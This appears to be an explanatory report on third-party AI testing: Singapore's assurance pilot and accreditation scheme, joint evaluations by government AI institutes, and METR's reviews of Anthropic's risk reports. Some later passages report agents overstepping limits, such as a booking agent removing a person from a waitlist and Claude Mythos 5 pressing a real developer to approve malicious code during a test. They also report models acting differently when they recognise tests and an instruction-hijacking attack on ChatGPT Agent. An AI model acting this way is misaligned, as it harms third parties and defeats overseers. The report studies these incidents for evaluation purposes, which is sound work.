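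Generative AI needs different tests because it produces free text. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation released Project Moonshot, a toolkit for benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). In 2025 IMDA extended the checklist to generative AI and mapped it to NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. The foundation expects the mapping to help companies that operate in both Singapore and the United States.

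### Seventeen applications, sixteen testers

The Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that use or sell generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Between March and May 2025, they tested applications from ten industries, including banking, health care and technology. About half of the 33 participants were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Germany, Taiwan and the United States.

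The organisers required each test to cover the whole application, not just the language model inside it, and to be run by someone other than the developer or user. Most of the applications summarised documents, looked up answers in a company's files or extracted data from text. Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff, and twelve had a person checking or acting on the output.

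Each organisation first chose the risks that mattered most to it. Inaccurate output was the most common concern, followed by unsafe content and breaches of regulations or internal rules. The testers then chose metrics for those risks. For a tool that screens job candidates, Fairly AI calculated the impact ratios that New York prescribes. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one metric was the share of refused questions that it should have answered.

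Standard benchmarks were of limited use because no public benchmark contains the right answers to questions about one bank's internal rules. Only five of the 17 tests used them, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025). The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test data, reported for 13 of the 17 applications. Five had problems with confidentiality or security, another five with slow or limited access to the application, and only three with repeatability. The firms had little time left to run tests once they had decided what to measure. Most used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total.

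Judging free text was also hard. Human experts are too slow to grade thousands of answers, so most testers used a second language model, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. This adds the judge's errors to those of the application. Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, of which 40 are wrong. If the judge catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly flags 5% of the right ones, it flags 32 + 48 = 80 answers. The measured error rate is then 8%, twice the true rate of 4%.

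Testers can correct for this if experts have graded a sample of the same answers:

true error rate = (share flagged − *f*) / (*d* − *f*),

where *d* is the share of wrong answers that the judge catches and *f* is the share of right answers that it flags. Here the formula gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 4%. But if a small sample had misleadingly put *f* at 3%, the corrected rate would be about 6.5%. The automated judge therefore reduces the experts' work but still depends on them.

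### Summaries of colonoscopy reports

Changi General Hospital wanted to test an application that reads reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples. The application uses a version of Anthropic's model Claude to extract eight key facts, such as the number and size of polyps. It then recommends when the patient should return, following guidelines from a US task force. The hospital hoped eventually to use the application without having someone verify every summary.

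The hospital had been scoring the summaries with a general-purpose metric from an open-source tool. Such metrics may give every fact equal weight. A summary with seven of eight facts right could score 87.5%, even if the wrong fact was the number of polyps and the patient would come back years too late as a result.

SoftServe, the testing firm, therefore checked each fact and the recommendation separately. The hospital supplied about 100 anonymised reports, with correct answers from medical experts, and changed its instructions to the application so that the application listed the eight facts in a fixed format. SoftServe also wrote the guidelines as rules in Python code. Simple scripts could then make the comparisons without using a language model as a judge.

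The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes five tests. The table applies them to an invented patient with six polyps, the largest 12 millimetres across. Under the example's simplified rule, a patient must return after three years if they have at least five polyps or any polyp of at least 10 millimetres, and later otherwise. The application counts only four polyps but gets the size right, and it recommends a return after three years.

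| Test | Comparison | Result for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| A | The application's facts with the experts' facts | Fail: four polyps instead of six |
| B | The application's recommendation with the experts' | Pass: three years in both |
| C | The application's facts with one another | Pass: no contradiction |
| D | The application's recommendation with the rules applied to its own facts | Pass: a 12-millimetre polyp means three years |
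| E | The experts' recommendation with the rules applied to the experts' facts | Pass |

Testing only the recommendation would have missed the counting error, which did no harm here because the size of the largest polyp led to the same interval. For a patient with six small polyps, the same error would delay the next examination. SoftServe found real cases in which the recommendation was right but at least one fact was wrong.

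SoftServe did not run Test E during the pilot, which was a significant omission. The reasons for some recommendations were unclear when compared with the guidelines, and the Python rules did not cover a few unusual combinations of facts. A mismatch could therefore come from the application, the experts or the rules. Test E would have exposed inconsistencies in the answer key that could otherwise be mistaken for errors in the application.

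The testers also reported that extracting one fact at a time seemed much more accurate than extracting all eight together, as the application did. This is weak evidence, because SoftServe prepared the answer key by extracting one fact at a time, so the comparison partly checks that method against its own output.

The whole exercise took about 30 hours, which is little time for a medical application, but 100 reports are too few to justify removing the human check. Even if every recommendation had been right, the true error rate could have been as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The participants acknowledged that 100 documents could not capture the variety of real reports, and they mentioned validating 1,000. They also suggested that the application quote the passage behind each fact, so that a doctor could check it quickly, and send cases with low confidence to a person. Sending those cases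 to a person would work only if the application's confidence were well calibrated, unlike that of the emotion-recognition software.

The results are confidential, so the public can learn how SoftServe tested the application but not how often the application was right. The same is true of the whole pilot, because IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see any results. This probably made it easier for banks and hospitals to take part, but it also means nobody can say how many of the 17 applications were reliable.

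### Lessons written down

IMDA published draft guidance for consultation in 2025 and the first full version in January 2026, after more than 60 companies commented. The full version covers inaccuracy, undesirable content, data leakage and attacks through malicious prompts. It also covers biased decisions, which the draft left out.

The guidance includes several of the pilot's lessons. SoftServe's separate check of the facts became "component testing", which means testing the parts of an application as well as its final output. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly despite retrieving irrelevant documents. The guidance also advises testers to have experts check a sample of an automated judge's decisions.

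IMDA sets no universal pass mark, so each organisation chooses its own threshold before testing, for instance by comparing the application with human performance or with an earlier version. IMDA recommends allowing none of the most serious failures, such as illegal content, in the benchmark test. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and by default requires 95% of responses to be safe.

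An organisation may change its threshold after seeing the results if it documents the evidence for doing so. Tightening a threshold is harmless, but loosening it is risky, as the British police showed with their face-matching software. It would be safer to require approval from someone who is not responsible for launching the application.

IMDA's suggested minimum of 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic is also too small. An application that gives unsafe responses 5% of the time would have a 21% chance of a perfect score on 30 independent prompts and an 8% chance on 50. It takes 59 prompts without a failure to show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of responses are safe.

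IMDA also repeated an arithmetic mistake from the pilot. In a guest article for the pilot's report, a founder of Guardrails AI wrote that catching a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would reveal at least one such failure only 63% of the time (1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63). Reaching 99.99% takes about 92,000. The correction strengthens the article's argument that testers cannot rely on the number of prompts alone. But a tester who trusted the published figure would treat 10,000 clean results as near-certain proof that the fault was absent, although a system with a 0.01% failure rate would produce them more than a third of the time.

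After the pilot, work continued in the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened on 7 July 2025 (OECD, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, 2026). GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported that the pilot and the sandbox had together tested 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. Some were agents, which can take actions as well as produce text. Only three applications in the pilot worked this way.

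IMDA published separate guidance for testing agents on 14 October 2026. It advises testers to examine which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) illustrates the need for this with an incident in Australia, where an agent that was supposed to book a gym class found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A test that checked only whether the class was booked would not have caught this behaviour.

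### Accrediting the testers

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 18 May 2026, with launch planned for the third quarter. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports the foundation's view that the programme is needed because companies that want an outside test have trouble choosing a tester, as there is no clear definition of a qualified AI testing firm and technical specialists are scarce.

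The accreditation scheme launched two weeks late, on 14 October, with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five also appear among the pilot's testers. SoftServe is not on the list.

The AI Verify Foundation grants the accreditation itself. The Singapore Accreditation Council, the national accreditation body, runs a separate programme for the management-system standard ISO/IEC 42001, described in its *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). Accreditation by the foundation gives a firm no role in any legal approval, unlike designation as a notified body in Europe.

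The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* lists five criteria:

- The firm can competently perform the specific tests it offers, judged against guidelines such as IMDA's.
- It has a relevant track record and a commitment to doing business in Singapore.
- Its finances are sustainable.
- It has the staff and systems to do the work.
- Its declared business matches its actual capabilities.

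Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, explained in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) that a firm may be accredited for some kinds of test but not others. The foundation warns that a test by an accredited firm does not guarantee that a system is safe, and does not cover later changes or problems that arise when the system connects to other software. The customer remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

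The five criteria do not include independence. New York's law, by contrast, requires independence but no proof of competence. ISO/IEC's definition of accreditation requires both competence and impartiality. The programme is meant for third-party testers, but a rule barring firms from testing systems that they helped to build, or that belong to their investors, would make the need for independence much clearer.

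The foundation is also in an awkward position because it promotes the firms it is supposed to judge. Resaro is one of its premier members, and the foundation may introduce accredited firms to customers. This isn't evidence of favouritism, and because the foundation charges no fees, it has one less incentive to approve weak applicants. The national accreditation body could take over the judging and leave the promotion to the foundation.

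### Same system, two testers

The argument for Singapore's approach is that testers need time to become competent, even if a law requires testing. The pilot gave firms practice on working applications, and the guidance included many of its lessons within a year. If Singapore does make testing compulsory, it will at least know roughly how long a test takes and where data are likely to be missing, whereas New York learned such things after its law was in force.

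The obvious weakness is that companies volunteer for testing, so they are not typical. A company that suspects that its chatbot makes up medical advice has little reason to invite a tester, and no duty to do so. The organisers also look for cases that will teach them something new, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVF sandbox overview* (2025). That is a sensible way to develop methods, but 30 such cases are weak evidence of the quality of AI applications in Singapore. The foundation could at least publish anonymous totals, such as how many applications met their own thresholds at the first attempt.

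Two competent firms may test the same system and reach different verdicts. Participants in the pilot wanted standards under which "same system, two testers = same outcome", according to the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Yifan Jia of AIDX, now one of the accredited firms, asked for results that customers could compare across tools and vendors. Accreditation does not make results comparable, because firms can follow the same guidance and still choose different data, metrics and judges. Resaro, for example, has a method that rates systems on a five-level scale instead of passing or failing them, according to Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance*.

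Two firms can also use the same name for a metric but define it differently. "Faithfulness" may mean that a source document supports the application's statements, or only that it does not contradict them. Suppose an application makes 100 statements, of which the source supports 85, contradicts three and does not mention the other 12. A firm using the first definition would report 85% faithfulness and a firm using the second would report 97%, so only the second firm would pass the application at a threshold of 95%.

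Singapore is trying to narrow such differences through a proposed international specification, ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. The specification is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia. The proposal is still at an early stage.

Two firms worked on Changi Airport's chatbot during the pilot, but one tried to provoke harmful content while the other simulated a wide range of customers, so their results cannot be compared directly. The foundation could now give every accredited firm the same application, with known faults planted in it, and publish how many each firm found and what error rate it reported. The annual renewal would be a good time to do this. If the results agreed closely, Singapore would have good grounds for requiring tests in areas such as health care. If they did not, a compulsory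 test would mainly encourage developers to look for the most lenient firm.

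## Joint tests by government AI institutes

Government institutes have already tried a version of this experiment on themselves, by testing the same AI model in several countries and comparing the scores. In water testing, an older field, a coordinator might send bottles of the same water to ten laboratories, which all measure the lead in it by one written protocol and report their results before seeing anyone else's. If each laboratory's own repeat measurements differ by 1% but the laboratories differ from one another by 20%, the protocol leaves something important unspecified, such as how long a bottle may stand before the test. Until the protocol specifies it, a single laboratory's result could easily be 20% off. If nine laboratories agree and the tenth is far off, the problem is probably at the tenth.

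A method is more reproducible when this spread between laboratories is smaller. Reproducibility ought to be easier to achieve for AI than for water, because every laboratory can download an identical copy of an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published its parameters.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), issued in San Francisco on 21 November, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some of their institutes test new models before developers release them. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*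 attributes the change to a new focus on the science of measurement.

### One model in three countries

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) published each institute's scores.

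| Institute | GSM8K accuracy | SQuAD 2.0 score | Prompt used for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

For GSM8K, all three institutes put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to write out its reasoning. Their first results still differed by more than five percentage points. Staff exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how the code extracted an answer from the model's text and how much text the model could write. Code that looks for a number after "The answer is" will miss the correct answer in "So she has 12 apples left", and a tight limit can cut the model off before it reaches the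 12.

The corrected scores are close, but a buyer who required at least 95% would accept the model on the American result and reject it on the British one. The ± figures match one standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8 points, so the gap of 1.6 points is about two standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25, and that figure overstates the role of chance because the formula assumes that each institute drew its own questions. The worked examples may have caused the gap, since the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight and their scores differed by 0.2 points.

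On SQuAD 2.0 the institutes deliberately varied their prompts, and the scores differed by up to 9.4 points. The F1 score combines precision (the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer) with recall (the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives). If the correct answer is "Treaty of Rome" and the model writes "Treaty of Rome in 1957", recall is 3/3, precision is 3/5 and F1 is 0.75. A prompt that makes the model answer more briefly can therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension. The American team changed both the instructions and the use of written reasoning, so its higher score does not show which change helped.

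### Telling method from chance

Suppose laboratories A and B give the same 1,000 questions to one model. A reports 84% correct and B reports 79%. They can start by comparing their results question by question. They agree on 900 questions. A marked the model right and B marked it wrong on 75, and the reverse happened on the other 25.

If A and B had used the same method, they would disagree only because of random variation between runs, and the 100 disputed questions would split about evenly. A split as uneven as 75 to 25 would occur less than once in a million times, so the difference in method almost certainly caused it.

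To find out which part of the method, the laboratories exchange their saved answers and grade each other's.

| | A's grader | B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from A's run | 84% | 80% |
| Answers from B's run | 83% | 79% |

Changing the grader moves the score by four points for either set of answers, while changing the run moves it by only one. The laboratories then read the 40 answers from A's run that only A's grader accepted, and find that B's grader rejects "1,200" when the answer key says "1200".

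The remaining point of difference may be due to chance. When B's grader scores both runs, the model answers 35 questions correctly only in A's run and 25 only in B's. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four. More runs would settle whether the difference is real, but the laboratories should repair the grader first.

### Ten languages and an automated judge

In early 2025 the network asked whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages,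 and a language model and human annotators graded the answers. The annotators judged 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable, and by their grades the models did slightly worse in most languages than in English.

The human and automated grades differed in more than 5% of cases in six of the ten languages, and in 18.9% of cases in Japanese. A low rate of disagreement can hide a serious fault. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the human graders and the automated judge disagreed about acceptability in only 10% of the answers, but the judge missed half of the harmful ones. The human graders marked 81 answers as unacceptable and the judge marked 41, so a laboratory that relied on the judge would report a failure rate of 10% instead of 20%. The judge often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful advice.

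Translation also changed what the institutes were testing. One English prompt asked a model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used an innocent-sounding word that means "copy". In another prompt, the translator turned the English word "Hello" into "Helo", and the model refused to translate it into Spanish because "Helo" is not an English word. Some Telugu answers counted as harmless because they were gibberish or irrelevant, so a model can look safer in a language it understands badly.

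Human grades were also inconsistent. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their own verdicts on a second reading. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on answers with similar content. Different institutes graded different languages, so differences between languages may partly reflect how strict the annotators were. The annotators could also see the automated judge's verdicts, which may have inflated the agreement between human and automated grades.

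Australia and Japan ran the tests in Mandarin and Japanese independently to see whether the computing environment affected the results. This could have been a useful comparison between laboratories, but Vij and colleagues do not compare the independent scores with Singapore's in their findings.

### Agents and their settings

The network's July 2025 exercise tested agents. In one part, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly fraudulent, and others were innocent but led the agent to a file with a hidden malicious instruction. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

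These rates are lower than those for chatbots in the language exercise, and the network suggests that agents may be harder to make safe. But the comparison is shaky because an agent could also receive a "fail" for failing an innocent task for technical reasons. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed this way. The pass rate therefore reflects competence as well as safety, so a more competent agent could score higher without being any safer.

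With 156 tasks, the standard error of a pass rate near 50% is about four percentage points, so chance could explain many of the differences between languages. The pass rate also depends on how answers are counted. For the same agent in English, the Canadian chapter of the report gives a pass rate of 57% and the French chapter gives 60%, possibly because the French team left out answers that nobody could classify.

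Two automated judges disagreed with the human graders about 23% and 28% of the time on average. In some tasks, an agent began to carry out a malicious request and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders marked this as a failure, but some automated judges marked it as a pass because the agent had not completed the request.

The other part of the exercise tested how well models solve hacking puzzles. British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models, called E and F, on 40 professional-level puzzles from the Cybench benchmark and 79 tasks from Intercode, which was much easier for these models. The teams ran each task ten times, then changed one setting at a time.

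| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Temperature (randomness of the output) raised from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, with little effect on model F |
| Limit on text per attempt doubled from 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) | Almost no additional successes |
| Instructions to reason added to the prompt | Intercode success fell from 67.5% to 62.0% for E and from 56.5% to 55.6% for F |
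| One worked example and step-by-step instructions added | Success fell to 62.8% for E and 50.8% for F |
| Python tool removed | Small drop in success, but E used 13 times as much text on Intercode and F 120 times |

In their overall statistical model, the teams found no significant effect from the prompts or from removing a single tool. Among the settings, only temperature had a clear effect, and only on model E. This may be because model F could choose only from the likeliest next words, which limited how often a higher temperature could produce odd ones, while E had no such restriction. Two laboratories could therefore both report a temperature of 1.0 and still run different tests if they restricted word choice differently.

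The report's summary reverses this result, stating that F's accuracy declined with temperature and that E was largely unaffected. *International joint testing exercise*, an account by the UK's AI Security Institute, repeats the statement. The detailed analysis consistently points to E as the model affected, so the summary is probably wrong and could lead a tester to tune the wrong model.

The scoring rule for repeated attempts can have a larger effect than any setting in the table. On about half of the Intercode tasks (49% for E and 57% for F), some attempts succeeded and others failed. A model that solves a task 30% of the time has an average score of 30% on that task, but a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The average suits a buyer who needs an agent to work every time, while the chance of at least one success suits someone worried about an attacker, who can keep trying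 and needs to succeed only once.

Faults in the test also lowered the scores. One prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment in 13% of E's failed attempts and 40% of F's, though some of those attempts might have failed anyway. Three laboratories using the same faulty setup could agree exactly on a score that was too low.

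### What the institutes agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight general principles that the members had agreed on by February 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should state their purpose in advance, describe their methods so that others can repeat them, check transcripts for errors, report uncertainty and consider different languages. These principles are largely uncontroversial, but it is harder to decide what must be identical when two laboratories test the same model.

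*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that laboratories comparing models always grade the answers in the same way, but choose how to obtain them according to the purpose of the test. A laboratory that wants to know how models respond to a particular prompt should keep the prompt fixed, while one that wants to know the most each model can do may adapt the prompt to each model. By this rule, the three SQuAD 2.0 scores measure different things, and averaging them would make little sense.

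The document also recommends that evaluators record the settings that caused trouble in the joint exercises, along with the model version, the code version and the company hosting the model. The host matters because some companies store a model's parameters with less precision to save money, which can make it perform worse. The output can also vary with how the host groups requests, even at a temperature of zero. Evaluators should keep full logs and check automated judges against human grades on a representative sample.

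The document recommends dividing the questions into separate sets so that evaluators don't tune their prompts to the test. Evaluators try out ideas on two to five questions, tune on 70–80% of the total and use the remaining 20–30% once, for the final score. The document notes that these percentages are only a rule of thumb. The advice is sound for a single laboratory, but for a comparison, A and B would also need to agree on the same 200 final questions. If each drew its own 200 from the 1,000, a gap of five points could easily be chance.

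The document covers only automated tests of a model's abilities with existing benchmarks. It leaves out agents, attacks on safeguards and the interpretation of results, and therefore has no rule for deciding whether two laboratories' scores agree. It also leaves open whether a cheaper, reduced version of an evaluation is good practice, and what a laboratory with little money should do first.

In February the members also did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm, how flexible report templates should be, how much to publish about dangerous abilities, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it. Individual institutes, speaking for themselves and not for the network, have since proposed answers to some of these questions, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*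 (2026). Canada's institute favours publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker. France's advises evaluators to begin with the decision the results will inform, and to run a light test before an expensive one. The members plan to work on agents next.

### How close this comes to a real comparison

The 2024 mathematics test comes closest to a comparison between laboratories, since three institutes measured one model and published separate scores. But they had not fixed the whole protocol in advance, and Singapore's score rose only after the teams had examined one another's work. This debugging found real faults, but it means the final agreement shows what three teams can achieve together. A customer usually hires one laboratory, which has no other laboratory's results to check its own against, so the first scores are the better guide to what a customer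 can expect. Their standard deviation was 3.4 points, compared with 0.9 after the corrections.

Three laboratories are also too few to measure a spread well. If their errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half to about six times the observed one. With ten laboratories, it narrows to about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

The later exercises had more participants, who divided the work. Singapore ran the main language tests and the fraud tasks, and each institute mostly graded its own languages. In the hacking tests, three teams ran the same baseline, but Seah and colleagues report the results by model and benchmark, not by team. This division suited the network's stated aim of learning about methods. It produced much of the evidence on how settings change scores, but it cannot show how much the institutes would differ if they worked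 alone.

The network could measure how much scores vary between laboratories with fairly little effort. All ten members could test the same open-weight model on the same questions, using a protocol written in advance, and submit their scores before seeing the others'. They could also grade the same few hundred saved answers without seeing the automated verdicts. This would distinguish disagreements about grading from differences in how they ran the model. If the scores had a standard deviation of two percentage points, a regulator with a 95% threshold would know that a score of 96% from one laboratory is not enough to establish that the model passes.

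## Outside evaluation of the most capable models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, as the government institutes did for much of their joint testing. The strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are closed, so an outsider can examine an unreleased version only if the developer allows it. The developer also writes most of the requirements. Anthropic, for example, sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities and publishes reports on how much risk its models pose. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. No regulator had to approve these changes, though they may be improvements.

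### Testing models and their safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a two-stage risk assessment. A developer's staff first measure what the model can do, such as how well it breaks into computer networks. They then assess the mitigations, including safeguards meant to stop people from misusing that ability. Outside evaluators can check or supplement either stage.

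The two stages need different versions of the model. A model trained to refuse hacking requests will do badly on a hacking test however skilled it is, so evaluators need a version without safeguards to measure its ability. To test the safeguards, they try to get past them in the version that customers will use.

METR, a non-profit evaluator in Berkeley, California, often measures ability by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person needs. Testers time people on a set of software tasks, run the model on the same tasks and fit a curve:

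chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon and *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is four hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. METR (2026) used such a measurement when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

These tests become less useful as models improve, because testers need longer tasks and have to pay people to complete them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that the models do so well that the tests can no longer measure further improvement.

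Testing can also do damage. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, which was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. With 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

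Models may behave differently when they recognise a test. According to XenoSpectrum, the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they recognised the tests or because they were better trained.

Testing safeguards has a more direct practical benefit, because developers can often fix the flaws evaluators find. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, had attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining two security flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

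A failed attack is harder to interpret. If the office's software sorts 200 letters correctly, evaluators can put a limit on its error rate, because the next letters will resemble those. But attackers choose their inputs and learn from each attempt, so evaluators can infer little about the next attacker from 200 failed attacks. Safeguards can also lapse without anyone attacking them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, and raised a past risk rating as a result. A single test before release could easily miss such a gap, so evaluators need to repeat their checks while the model is in use.

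### Access, independence and freedom to publish

Apollo Research, a London organisation that specialises in studying deceptive behaviour by AI, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it. Anthropic released a later version. The public learned of the advice because Anthropic chose to include it in the system card, the document it publishes with each model. The table compares four evaluators.

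| Evaluator | Example of access | Independence | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards | Part of the British government | Issued its own report on the Mythos 5 incident |
| CAISI | Unreleased models, under agreements with developers | Part of the US Commerce Department | Has published evaluations of Chinese models, while the government keeps its framework for testing before release secret |
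| METR | Internal documents, data and staff at Anthropic | Non-profit, but some staff have close social ties to AI companies | Publishes its reviews, subject to redaction by the company |
| Apollo Research | An early version of Claude Opus 4 | Private, and dependent on developers for access to unreleased models | Advice on Opus 4 appeared in Anthropic's system card |

Government institutes don't depend on a developer's money, but they answer to ministers. The Commerce Department's 2025 statement establishing CAISI also gives it the task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. That is a reason to look carefully at its choice of tests when it compares American models with Chinese ones, though it doesn't make its measurements wrong.

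METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment, conducted with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risk that AI agents used inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. It states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company socially and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR disclosed the social ties, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some relationships tolerated in AI evaluation would disqualify an accountant from an audit.

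The objection about authority seems stronger than the one about social ties. METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence severely and in public, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that social ties keep it quiet. But METR has so far agreed with the company's overall rating in its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, so nobody knows what would happen if it concluded that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

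### METR reviews the August risk report

Anthropic's August report covers the models it had by July 2026, including unreleased ones. One section is about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from this as "low", up from "very low" in the previous report.

The section's argument rests on eight claims, listed in the contents of Anthropic's report. One is that the models probably aren't hiding strong abilities. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that the company doesn't know about. Anthropic bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It then argues that if a model were misaligned in some situations, monitoring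 and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. If the misalignment affected all of the model's behaviour, Anthropic claims only that the safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent one.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, but redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions.

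Their best guess was that Anthropic had the rating right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

A low risk rating that depends on a model's limited ability is little evidence of how risky the next model will be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim, a 1% chance that a model with such an aim is capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 20% chance that monitoring fails to stop it. The combined risk is 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.20, or one in 5,000. If the next model is more capable and the 1% becomes 50%, the risk rises to one in 100, even if the other two probabilities stay the same.

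The reviewers also thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report. Readers of the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about one of the main safeguards, and only someone with access to the private version could have told them so.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's method would detect a higher risk if there were one. Suppose an assessment returns "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. Someone who starts out thinking the two equally likely should be only 58% sure that the risk is low after reading a "low" result (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70)). These numbers are also invented, but they show how a report's conclusion can be correct even though the report is weak evidence for it.

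### The same verdict on earlier reports

METR had previously judged a conclusion separately from the evidence given for it. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, partly because those models had limited capabilities.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions, and cited earlier research in which people struggled to answer similar surveys accurately. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one.

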